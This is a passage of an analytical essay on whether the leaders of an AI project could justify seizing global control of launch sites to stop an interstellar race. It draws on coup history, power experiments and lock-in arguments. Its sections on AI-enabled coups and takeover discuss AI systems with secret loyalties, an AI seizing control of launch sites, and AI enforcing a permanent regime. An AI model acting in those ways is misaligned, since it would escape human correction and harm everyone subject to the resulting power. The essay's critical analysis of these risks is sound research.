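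It might do this with space-based interceptors, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes as satellites that ram ballistic missiles whose engines are still firing. They are the most contentious part of Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system. Such an interceptor could also destroy a rocket on its way to orbit.

*Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) estimates that a system sized to cover today's fixed launch sites would cost about $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. Golden Dome may cost about $1.2 trillion over the same period. Occupying the best orbits and the best sites on the Moon, which a state could do without force, wouldn't keep rivals out, because it would make a comparable presence in space only about 5–7 per cent more expensive for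 them.

Rivals could launch more rockets at once than the interceptors could handle. They could also jam or hack the satellites, attack them with lasers or missiles, strike American launch sites, or threaten war on Earth. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), Russia regards the destruction of American satellites as part of its plan for nuclear war, and has invested in anti-satellite weapons to keep its nuclear deterrent credible. Because interceptors that could stop a Russian space probe could also stop Russian missiles, Russia might attack them even if it had no interest in reaching other stars.

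The first American space weapons are already in orbit. On 14 September 2026, the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, became the first Pentagon official to confirm this publicly (Moalem, 2026, *Spacepower without ownership*), but he didn't say what the weapons are. Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (2026, *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor*) think US strategy still lacks an explanation of what using such weapons would achieve in a war.

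Stone and colleagues put the chance that locking rivals out would give the first mover a decisive strategic advantage at about 5 per cent. They think it about 85 per cent likely that growth in space gives the first mover a big lead that a well-resourced rival could still make up, and 10 per cent likely that power in space reflects power on Earth. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it. The United States and China might also strike a bargain, and Forethought suggests that American dominance in launches could shape the terms of that bargain even if no space race happens.

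These estimates are about the next stage of space industry, so they don't directly give the chance of stopping interstellar probes. But they make it doubtful that a real project could keep every launch site closed, as the leaders in the example can.

### Whether agreement would come too late

Tännsjö thinks a world government can't be established by agreement, and the leaders could say the same of a launch treaty. Their best evidence is the speed of technological change. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Intelsat took nine years to move from interim to permanent agreements, even though it dealt only with telephone calls and television.

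The first irreversible step may also come before anyone launches a spacecraft toward another star. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could grab the resources of the solar system, which might give it a billion times as much energy as the sunlight reaching Earth. It could then outgrow everyone else without a war, and others would have to negotiate over the stars with a power that already ruled them.

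But nobody is close to launching an interstellar race today. Voyager 1 travels at about 17 kilometres per second and would need some 75,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star. That leaves time to agree on rules before anybody knows who would win. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Space governance* suggests that agreement may be most feasible on issues that aren't urgent, such as settling beyond the solar system. States could also agree now on rules that apply only later. *How to Make the Future Better* proposes agreements that take effect once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's.

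People who don't care about wasted stars could also support a ban on interstellar launches. Another EA Forum post, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, proposes such a ban because settlers in other star systems might create dangers that could destroy a whole galactic civilisation.

If a moratorium holds and a decade's delay loses a billionth of all attainable value, then waiting the 200 years that Wendt expects a world state to take would lose about a fifty-millionth. A moratorium could therefore come first, and the much harder question of who gets which stars could be settled later. Its members would still have to detect and stop cheating for as long as it lasted.

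The leaders might worry that talks would warn their rivals and ruin any later chance of a seizure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a race is 90 per cent likely and would destroy 90 per cent of the value. An immediate attempt has a 50 per cent chance of creating an authority that realises 70 per cent of the value, and a failed attempt destroys a fifth of what is left. On average, the attempt realises about 43 per cent. Now suppose that talking first cuts the chance of a successful seizure to 30 per cent. An attempt after failed talks would realise about 32 per cent of the value on average, but successful talks would preserve all of it. Talking first is then better if the talks have more than about a 16 per cent chance of success. Even if talking made a later seizure impossible, that threshold would rise only to about 29 per cent.

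### When seizure would be the only remedy

For a seizure to be the only way to prevent the race, five things would have to be true together.

1. A rival can launch before even a short moratorium could take effect.
2. At least one government that can launch would refuse a moratorium or break it.
3. The states willing to cooperate couldn't stop that government, even with the project's help.
4. The project could stop it alone, without starting a war as destructive as the race.
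5. Closing the launch sites once would not win enough time for an agreement.

The third and fourth conditions are hard to satisfy together, because whatever the project can do alone, it can usually also do on behalf of a coalition. Both could hold if the plan depended on secrecy and any ally might leak it, or if the allies would forbid it. But if allies examined the leaders' forecasts and still said no, the leaders would have a reason to doubt the plan.

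If the fifth condition is false, the leaders might need to disable the sites but wouldn't need to rule anyone afterwards. In the example, the leaders have established none of the first three conditions. They estimate that a full treaty would take ten years, but they have a year to ask two governments for a pause.

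## Whether an authority that took power by force would use the resources well

Suppose the leaders ask both governments for a pause and both refuse. Whether seizing power would then improve the future depends on how well the new authority would use the stars it saved. The earlier table gave the q, the fraction of value the authority would realise, that the leaders would need, but not the q they should expect. The comparison also assumed that if the leaders held back, people would make perfect use of whatever remained after a race, which is doubtful.

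### What competition could do to people's values

A race could change what people want as well as use up what they own. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that evolution might gradually eliminate everything we care about, even while it kept producing intelligent and complex life. Future minds may be software that anyone can copy and edit. If minds that only work leave more copies than minds that also play or fall in love, the workers will eventually outnumber the rest, even though nobody wanted this. Minds might even lose consciousness if it gives no economic advantage.

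Bostrom thought that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. He later wrote that a singleton could change the conditions that determine which traits spread, for instance by taxing minds that only work and subsidising minds that enjoy their lives.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they were more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease.

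Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If competition is bound to produce such a future whenever all three are missing, the chance of that future is at least as high as the chance that all three are missing. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of no world government, a 50 per cent chance that coordination fails if there is no world government, and a 40 per cent chance that defenders have no strong advantage if both are missing. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 10 per cent.

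Only one of these remedies needs a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves. As for defence, some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers couldn't yet reach them by sea. Settled star systems might be equally hard to attack, in which case people could ignore their competitors once the race was over.

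Assadi also points out that competition largely produced the present world, which contains many good things. A world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time that remains. To protect people's values from competition permanently, it would need leaders whose authority was almost impossible to remove.

### Why saving the stars is not enough

A civilisation could survive and keep every star, yet still miss most of the value it could have achieved. It might fill galaxies with digital servants designed never to complain, or with monuments that benefit nobody. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of its Better Futures series, argues that only a narrow range of futures would realise most of the possible value. William MacAskill, who leads this work, once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at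 less than 1 per cent of what it might be. He now estimates it at 5 to 10 per cent.

These figures are guesses, but they show how much could depend on who decides. Raising the future from 5 to 10 per cent of its potential would double its value, while preventing a race that burns a quarter of the resources would raise its value by only a third.

Forethought found that a surprising number of readers of its drafts thought a global dictator would, under the right conditions, work out what is valuable and pursue it. If they are right, the leaders have a strong case for taking power by force. A sole ruler would realise nearly all the value, while independent groups would realise the same amount minus whatever they used up in the race.

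A dictator could learn what is good and not care. He could also refuse to listen to moral arguments that might change his aims. Advice from a very capable AI wouldn't solve this, because he might ask it only how to get what he already wants. And if there are no moral facts independent of what people value, careful thinkers with different starting points may never agree. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best, and so about how to use the galaxies' resources.

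A more hopeful argument is that someone who owns a galaxy can satisfy every ordinary selfish wish with a tiny part of it, so even a weak concern for others might direct the rest. Forethought answers with a rough estimate that billionaires give away little of their potential income. They own about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. This is weak evidence, since nobody has ever been rich enough to run out of selfish uses for money. But some selfish wishes may have no limit, and a ruler might want ever more shrines to himself or collect galaxies for the sake of owning them.

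### One ruler or many owners

Suppose one person in ten has values that would lead them to use resources as well as possible, and everyone else would produce nothing of value with theirs. The second assumption is too harsh, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that value grows in proportion to resources. A ruler chosen at random then has a 10 per cent chance of producing all the possible value, while giving everyone an equal share would produce 10 per cent of it for certain. On average, the two arrangements are equally good.

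The table shows what happens when these assumptions change.

| Arrangement | Average share of the best possible value |
|---|---|
| Sole ruler chosen at random | 10% |
| Equal division without a race | 10% |
| Equal division after a race burns a quarter | 7.5% |
| The same, if trade doubles what people with good values control | 15% |
| Sole ruler who seized power, if one seizer in twenty has good values | 5% |

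Trade can help because people want different things. If a tenth of people have good values and the rest only want pleasant lives near home, the rest can trade their claims to distant galaxies for more of the Milky Way. People with good values could then end up with nearly everything. But if half of the others always want more galaxies, only 45 per cent of the population sells. If the buyers divide what is for sale in proportion to what they already own, people with good values raise their share from 10 to about 18 per cent.

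Groups with different values can sometimes gain from trade without exchanging territory. For example, a group that values bliss and another that values wisdom might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But if everyone always wants more and each group needs the resources for something different, trade may achieve almost nothing. Forethought compares this to two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods.

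Dividing the stars among a few powers is much less promising than dividing them among billions of people. If three rulers divide the stars and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of having good values, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one of them does. With 44 owners, the chance is about 99 per cent. In both cases, owners with good values hold an average of 10 per cent of the stars before trade, but trade can't increase the share used well if no owner has good values. The project's leaders could therefore object that a race between two governments might leave the stars to two dictators.

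In a divided world, a group that doesn't mind cruelty could also threaten to create enormous suffering unless others hand over their stars. Forethought says it has not studied this problem in depth, but it thinks that carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. A sole ruler would face no such threats. An authority could instead ban them, enforce trades, and let owners decide how to use their own stars. That would be better for the world than a ruler who chose every use, provided the authority did nothing more.

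The 5 per cent figure for people who seize power assumes that seizing power selects for bad values. A seizure by an AI project might instead select for technical foresight and a sense of how much is at stake. Evidence of how past leaders behaved after taking power for the common good could substantially raise or lower the figure.

If a divided world would use its resources only a tenth as well as possible, the q the leaders need is a tenth of the figure in the earlier table. With an even chance of success and an even chance of a race that burns 30 per cent, they need about 10.2 per cent, so a ruler chosen at random would fall just short. If a race is 90 per cent likely and would burn 90 per cent, they need only about 2.3 per cent, which even the worse ruler, at 5 per cent, would meet. But if trade let the divided world realise half the value of its resources, they would need about 11.4 per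 cent in that second case, and both rulers would fall short.

The case for a sole ruler is therefore strongest when a race would be very destructive and trade would achieve little. The physics of launching probes supports a low estimate of waste more than a high one. There is strong evidence that trade lets people with different aims benefit each other, but it comes from experience on Earth, which is a poor guide to people whose wants have no limit. Nobody yet knows how much a sole ruler would gain over a race or trade.

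The argument for seizure also has a selfish version. If nobody else will ever share the leaders' values, the leaders lose nearly everything they care about unless they rule. Forethought calculates that if a person with a billionth of the world's power increased it a hundredfold, this would raise the value of the future, by that person's standards, by only about one part in a million. It therefore recommends acting on the hope that people's values will converge. This reply doesn't cover the leaders, because they could multiply their power far more than a hundredfold. But if nobody else will ever share their values, everybody else would regard their success as a nearly total loss.

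### If value does not grow in proportion to resources

Equal division looks much better if value levels off as resources grow. In the earlier example, the full resources of the cosmos were at 30 on the flattening curve, and a tenth of them was at 3. People with good values would realise about 99.5 per cent of all possible value with their tenth, and still about 98 per cent if a race used up a quarter of it. A ruler chosen at random would realise only 10 per cent on average. Someone who thinks value levels off in this way should therefore strongly prefer equal division to rule by one person chosen at random.

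The opposite is true if a single vast civilisation is worth more than many small ones combined. If value grew with the square of resources, a tenth of the stars would yield only 1 per cent of the value, and the random ruler's 10 per cent chance would be ten times better. This view is less common, and it is hard to see why galaxies millions of light years apart should add to one another's value in this way.

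Suffering complicates both cases. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that even if a future can only be so good, there is probably no limit to how bad it can be, because ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad. It estimates that roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If one person in a thousand were cruel and used their share to cause suffering, an equal division would give cruel people about 10¹⁹ systems. A sole ruler chosen at random would control all 10²², with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being cruel.

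The average amount of suffering is the same. But on a view that puts a low limit on goodness and none on badness, the suffering could outweigh everything good in the divided world. An authority that prevents torture everywhere and otherwise leaves people alone might then be best. It would need more power than a launch authority, because it would have to inspect what people did in distant galaxies.

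### How AI could make a regime permanent

Past rulers died, and their successors often wanted something else. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly, and to build institutions that would probably pursue them competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

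A ruler could try to make their rule permanent by giving an AI a constitution and control of enough police or weapons to enforce it. The AI could store exact copies of itself in many places. If one copy drifted from its original goals, others could detect the difference and restore it. No copy would need to age or die, and computers could correct errors in the stored constitution before they accumulated. All this assumes that developers can give an AI stable goals. Even if they can, permanent rule would be possible but not necessarily likely.

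According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, lock-in is reasonably likely this century, and at least as likely as extinction. The paper also describes how a short period in power could become permanent. A dictator who is sure of only ten years could use them to develop ways of holding power for another twenty, and AGI might arrive during those twenty years. This is a serious problem for leaders who plan to hold the launch sites only until a treaty is ready, because ten years of undisputed control would give them time to make it permanent.

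Restraint doesn't guarantee an open future either. If defenders have the advantage in space, whoever first settles a region might keep it forever, along with whatever values they brought. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that AI might also enforce deals between several powers forever. Dictatorships could then control their shares of the universe permanently. Still, a mistake by one of many owners would be permanent only in that owner's territory, not everywhere as it would be under a sole ruler.

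### Taking power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) analyses how AI could let a small group take power without the many helpers that past coups needed. As *How to Make the Future Better* summarises it, AI systems could be loyal to one leader instead of an institution, AI systems could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect, or a small group could have sole access to AI that is very good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. The project in the example already has such sole access. Its leaders could act without persuading many colleagues, so they would lose a chance to hear that they were wrong.

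Davidson sees a close parallel between such a coup and a takeover by AI. In both cases, people build AI more capable than themselves and the AI seizes power, but in a coup it does so for the small group that controls it rather than for itself.

He has also argued that a takeover by people might be worse than one by an AI. Today's models tend to be more patient and honest than most people, and developers can try to train out cruelty, which often helped our ancestors. But an AI that seized power would have shown that its training had failed, so its other values might also be bad, or so alien that it would fill the galaxies with things worth nothing to anyone. A human ruler would probably value some things that other people do, such as friendship or pleasure. The comparison is too uncertain to give the leaders much support. They can't justify a seizure just by showing that an AI would rule worse,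 and if they had their AI take control of every launch site, they would risk both kinds of takeover, since the AI could act for itself or for them.

### Nowhere else to go

Ilya Somin, a law professor, argues in a Cato Institute essay that even a democratic world government would be dangerous because people could not emigrate from it. People have more reason to inform themselves before moving abroad than before voting, because moving lets them choose which government to live under, while a single vote almost never changes an election. Emigration has also saved millions of people from oppressive governments.

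A world government would have no rivals either. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and Hadshar notes that the Soviet Union had to compete visibly with states that were run differently and did better. Without rivals, a regime could stagnate without penalty. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, thinks stagnation could even help it survive, because a rule against all change is easier to follow than one against only the changes that threaten the regime.

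Somin also worries that small annual risks add up. If a democratic world government had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of becoming one within a century. (His essay gives 37 per cent, which is the chance that it would stay democratic.) He thinks that even if a world government forms, the chance of a totalitarian world state within the next century or two is much less than 50 per cent, but that the outcome would be bad enough to matter at far lower odds.

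One reply is that an authority with limited powers would be much less dangerous. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that enforces a few background conditions and is almost undetectable in daily life. It could preserve many different societies, so that people could compare them and copy what worked. A world authority could also force states to let people move between them.

Somin doubts that such limits would last. Central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power despite federal constitutions, often during crises. An end date, like the one Forethought wants for an interim AGI project, might help. *How to Make the Future Better* quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should expire after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". But an authority that can disable any launch site could ignore its end date.

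AI might make the limits harder to break. If an AI can enforce a ruler's wishes for millions of years, it could also enforce a constitution that limits the authority to preventing a ruinous race. The leaders would have to give up the ability to change the AI's instructions, and outsiders would need a way to check that they had. Any error in the constitution might then last as long as the AI did, unless the constitution gave people a safe way to amend it.

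Even this authority could trap people who wanted to escape it, because it would control launches, the only way to leave the solar system. It could reduce this danger by granting a licence to any group that accepted limits on how many stars it burned, whatever kind of society the group wanted to found. If it could refuse a licence for other reasons, it could stop its critics from leaving.

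## What the record shows about people who take power for the common good

The project's leaders need two figures that they can't get from astronomy. The first is how often people wrongly convince themselves that they should take power. In the example of a thousand groups, a decision to seize power was probably wrong if this rate was 30 per cent and probably right if it was one per cent. The second is how often people who take power for a limited time then give it up. Experiments provide evidence about the first figure, and the history of coups and emergencies provides evidence about the second.

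### What people do with power in the laboratory

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, put 162 students at a Swiss business school in charge of other students' pay. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. By default the leader got 220 points, which were worth real money, and each follower got 190. A leader could give up 10 points to raise followers' pay, or take 50 extra points, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost their followers 180. The followers sat in the same room but didn't know who their leader was.

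In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) repeated the design with 149 student leaders at another European university. The table shows how many leaders in each experiment took extra points at their followers' expense.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
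| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Having more options made leaders more selfish in both experiments, while having more followers did so only in the first. Even the effect of options is a little fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues put back 14 leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to be anonymous.

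Neither experiment isolates the effect of power very well. The fourth option gave leaders three times as much as the third, so it was also more tempting. Leaders with three followers could take the 50 points while each follower lost only 20, instead of one follower losing 60, and may have felt that they were doing less harm. But seizing control over space would also offer an enormous prize and spread the loss over billions of people.

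Bendahan and colleagues ran a second experiment that comes closer to testing whether leaders keep a promise. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3 per cent chose the selfish option. Then 168 of them became leaders and made 15 decisions each. Partway through, 72 of the leaders received extra followers and later the fourth option. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 81 per cent of those who gained power took it at least once in the last ten decisions, compared with 53 per cent of those whose power stayed the same. Students who scored high on a test of honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but scoring high did not protect them from the effect of power.

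The project's leaders sincerely believe that they would share out the stars fairly. Most of these students also knew what a fair leader would do, but many of them acted differently within the hour.

Power may also affect how people reason. Giurge and colleagues told students how much power they would have, then asked them to work through three moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. The students ranked the considerations that mattered most to them, and on average gave 39 per cent of the weight to principles such as justice and the good of everyone. Students who would lead three followers gave these principles about 7 percentage points less weight than those who would lead one, although the dilemmas had nothing to do with their pay. It is unclear whether this change made them more selfish, because the result depended on the statistical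 model.

An experiment in *Abuse of power* (Hoeft and Mill, 2024) resembles a launch authority more closely, because it had one person enforce a rule that they could break themselves. In each of 30 rounds, four players had 20 tokens each and could put any number into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid half a token to each player, so the group did best if everyone contributed, but each player did better by holding back. One player, picked at random for the whole game, could fine the others at no cost. Hoeft and Mill counted a fine as abuse when this enforcer had contributed less than the person fined.

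More than 80 per cent of enforcers abused their position at least once in 30 rounds. That is a low threshold, but abuse also grew more over time among enforcers who could wipe out everyone else's earnings than among those who could impose only moderate fines. Showing the players what each person had contributed reduced abuse by the stronger enforcers, even though nobody could punish them, but not by the weaker ones. A launch authority could similarly abuse its position by launching its own probes while stopping everyone else's, so it would be worth requiring it to publish its launches even if nobody could overrule it.

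### Lying for the benefit of a group

The project's leaders would act as a group, and each could believe that the others stood to benefit. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 experimental conditions in which 10,923 people could lie to increase their group's pay. The average was about 36 on a scale where 0 means honesty and 100 means lying as profitably as possible.

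In the most common game, one person privately rolls a die and reports the number to a partner, who then rolls another die and reports that number. They get paid only if the numbers match, and higher numbers pay more. Honest pairs would match about 17 per cent of the time, but the pairs in these experiments reported a match 52 per cent of the time. Of the people whose partners reported a six in every round, 68 per cent claimed a match in every round, compared with 26 per cent of everyone else. Money may explain some of that gap, since matching a six pays the most, but lying also increased as the games went on. A colleague who has already gone along with smaller deceptions may therefore be a poor check on the project's leaders.

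Groups lied less when their lies hurt outsiders, such as other participants or a charity. The difference was about 17 points on the scale, though it was clear only in games where everyone reported at the same time. Leaders who think their seizing power helps everybody would not feel this restraint, because they don't see any victims.

These averages need caution, partly because the experiments behind them varied enormously. Data Colada, a blog on which behavioural scientists check published research, criticised an earlier meta-analysis of individual lying for combining experiments too different to average. Leib and colleagues adapted their scale from that meta-analysis. They found about 27 points less lying in field experiments than in laboratory ones. Nineteen of their 123 conditions come from papers co-written by Francesca Gino, whose tenure Harvard revoked in 2025 after finding misconduct,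 which she denies, in other work. Those papers did not contribute to the results on dice or on harm to outsiders.

These experiments show that people favour themselves and their groups, but none asked people whether the world would be better off under their rule, so they give the leaders only part of the evidence they need. Grosch, Müller and colleagues (2025) wrote that research had not yet established how taking on a leadership role itself affects people. But if at least a quarter of students take money from others when they have the least power, it would be surprising if only one in a hundred would-be rulers deceived themselves about a far larger prize. The leaders might be more careful than students because so much depends on their decision, but they would need evidence of that. A 30 per cent rate of self-deception is a more reasonable starting point than one per cent.

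### How people who seize power explain themselves

A coup is illegal, so the soldiers who carry one out have to justify it by something other than the law. *Coups, Justification, and Democracy*, by Yukawa, Kushima and Hidaka, studies the aims that coup leaders give. One familiar aim is to rescue the nation, and juntas often put it in their names. Portugal had a National Salvation Junta in 1974, and Poland a Military Council of National Salvation in 1981. The officers who overthrew Niger's president in 2023 called themselves the National Council for the Safeguard of the Homeland.

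The Portuguese coup ended decades of dictatorship and led to free elections within a year, while the Polish council imposed martial law to crush a trade union. A ruler's claim to be saving the nation is therefore a poor guide to whether they will restore freedom or remove it.

Popular support for a coup is not an independent check on the plotters' judgement if they helped to mobilise it. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, alliances between soldiers and civilians are a normal part of coups. The plotters of Egypt's 2013 coup mobilised a protest movement against President Mohamed Morsi, and officers in Sudan used mass demonstrations to justify taking power in 2019.

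Supporters of a takeover may also want something different from what they get. In Afrobarometer surveys, 54 per cent of Africans said they would support a military takeover if elected leaders abused their power. Most of those who favour such takeovers want the soldiers to hand power to another elected government afterwards.

### Whether coups lead to democracy

Political scientists disagree about how often coups lead to competitive elections. In *Coups and Democracy* (2014), Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found that the great majority of successful coups before the Cold War ended in 1991 installed rulers who lasted, while most of those afterward led to competitive elections within five years. They attribute the change to pressure from abroad, since the countries that depended most on Western aid were the first to hold elections after coups.

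Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell, in *Coup d'État or Coup d'Autocracy?* (2016), studied coups from 1950 to 2008 and argued that a coup against a dictator makes democracy more likely. A new ruler needs support at home and abroad and can get some of it by promising elections. Even a failed coup may frighten a dictator into reform.

George Derpanopoulos, Erica Frantz and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion in *Are Coups Good for Democracy?* (2016). They found that coups in dictatorships were followed more often by a new dictatorship than by democracy, and that governments became more violent towards their citizens. In a reanalysis the same year, Michael Miller objected to their use of fixed effects, a method that compares each country with itself at other times. Countries that never became democracies can drop out of such a comparison, and Miller argued that losing so many of them had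 hidden a real benefit. Fixed effects are usually used because countries with many coups differ from others in lasting ways, and researchers using a simpler comparison might mistake those differences for effects of the coups.

Both sides could be right about the facts, because they are partly answering different questions. Suppose a dictatorship has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a democracy over the next few years, and a coup raises this to 15 per cent. The coup triples the chance of democracy, but 85 per cent of such coups are followed by dictatorship. Coups also tend to happen when a regime is already weak, so some countries that became democracies after a coup might have done so anyway.

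The second figure matters more to the project's leaders, because they need to know how likely a person who seizes power is to hand it over. They would take power from every government on Earth, including democracies, so showing that a coup improves the prospects of a country that is already a dictatorship would not help them much.

Recent coups look more like those of the Cold War. Soldiers took power in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023, and by the end of 2025 none of these countries had handed power to a freely elected civilian. Gabon's coup leader, Brice Oligui Nguema, held an election in April 2025 and won more than 90 per cent of the vote. Mamady Doumbouya of Guinea promised not to run for president and then ran. An election within five years is therefore weak evidence that a ruler has given up power.

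### Two coups in Mali

In Mali, one coup leader held on to power and another gave it up. In March 1991, after soldiers had shot protesters in the capital, Lieutenant Colonel Amadou Toumani Touré arrested Moussa Traoré, who had ruled since his own coup in 1968. Touré then led the Transitional Committee for the Salvation of the People, which had more civilians than soldiers. Many of its members came from the unions and associations that had organised the protests. A national conference drafted a constitution that summer, voters approved it in January 1992, and Touré handed power to an elected president, Alpha Oumar Konaré, in June.

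In August 2020, after months of protests against President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta, another group of officers arrested him and formed the National Committee for the Salvation of the People. They also promised elections. Under pressure from ECOWAS, the bloc of West African states, they accepted an 18-month transition under an interim president. But their leader, Colonel Assimi Goïta, became vice-president, and in May 2021 he arrested the interim president and took his place. The government missed election dates in February 2022 and February 2024. In July 2025 Mali's unelected legislature gave Goïta a renewable five-year term without an election.

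Both juntas used nearly the same name and both had a timetable, so neither rescue language nor a promised date explains the difference. One likely explanation is that Touré faced people who could make him keep to the date. In 1991 the groups that had just helped bring down a government were sharing power with him, and they could have filled the streets again. Mali also depended on Western donors, who increasingly expected elections after the Cold War.

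Mali's rulers again faced outside pressure the second time. ECOWAS imposed severe sanctions in January 2022, then lifted most of them that July in return for another timetable. But Goïta had replaced French troops with Russian mercenaries, and in January 2025 Mali left ECOWAS. The country was also fighting a jihadist insurgency, which its rulers could always cite as a reason to delay elections.

Two cases can't separate these causes from the character of the two men. Touré may simply have wanted power less. He also had something to gain by leaving, because the handover made him popular enough to win the presidency in an election ten years later. (Soldiers overthrew him in 2012.)

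### Emergency powers

The project's leaders may prefer to compare themselves to governments that take extra powers in an emergency, since these powers usually have a legal basis and a stated end. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), a study of 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016, found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. For example, if four in a hundred democracies would normally decline in a given year, seven in a hundred would decline under a state of emergency.

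Some of this difference may come from whatever caused the emergency, because a war or an uprising can damage a democracy by itself. Most emergencies don't destroy democracy, but these governments still faced courts, parliaments and voters, and the project's leaders would not.

A government can also use someone else's failed attempt to seize power as the emergency that justifies expanding its own. After part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow the government in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared a state of emergency that lasted two years, and his government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. If the attack on the launch sites failed, rival governments could use it to tighten control over their own people. The damage from a failed attempt, d in the earlier formula, should include the harm from that tighter control.

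### How far this carries over to a world authority

Marinov and Goemans credit foreign pressure for many of the elections held after coups, but a world authority would face little such pressure. If AI did the work of its soldiers and officials, it would also lack Touré's reason to fear protests. A world authority would therefore probably be less likely to give up power than coup leaders have been, unless outsiders keep some means of forcing it to leave.

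Rulers often cling to power because they fear what will happen to them when they lose it. A Malian court sentenced Traoré to death after his fall, although he later received a pardon. The project's leaders might have less to fear, and so be more willing to step down, especially if governments promised them immunity in advance. But the leaders would have to trust those governments to keep the promise after they gave up their weapons, and a ruler who doubted this would have a reason to stay in power.

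A handover would also be harder to recognise. Rose Hadshar told Qureshi that elections could continue while a few people with control of AI chose the candidates, shaped public opinion and made the important decisions. A researcher who counted elections would wrongly record that power had been returned. A better test for a launch authority is whether someone else can overrule it and close down its interceptors.

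Coup leaders also had no advanced AI to advise them, so the project's leaders might claim to be exceptions. An AI might predict the consequences of seizing power much better than any colonel could. But it might instead just produce better arguments for what the leaders already want, and they might not be able to tell the difference. Outsiders could test the AI by scoring its forecasts of many events that will be settled within months. This would show whether it predicts well in general, but not whether it can predict how the leaders will behave after ten years in power, which they also need to know.

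The leaders could ask the AI about the historical record instead of their own intentions. It should be able to report how often people who made similar promises kept them, and what distinguished those who did. If it predicts that these leaders will be different, it should cite something outsiders can check, such as a shutdown switch that someone else controls.

The record also leaves out many relevant cases. Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded, so the chance of success, s, was about half. But their count begins when plotters act openly, so it misses conspiracies that the police broke up and plans that the plotters abandoned. Someone still at the planning stage therefore had a lower chance of success. An AI project far ahead of its rivals might do better than a group of colonels, but it would also have to take control of rival nuclear powers,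 which no past coup required.

The record of successful seizures also contains no direct evidence of how people who failed, or never tried, would have ruled. The United States, for example, did not use its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s to impose a world government. People who decline such a chance may be more cautious and less attached to power than those who take it, and they might have governed better than the rulers in the record. If so, the record understates how well people in general would rule, but this doesn't apply to the project's leaders, because they join those who took the chance once they decide to attack.
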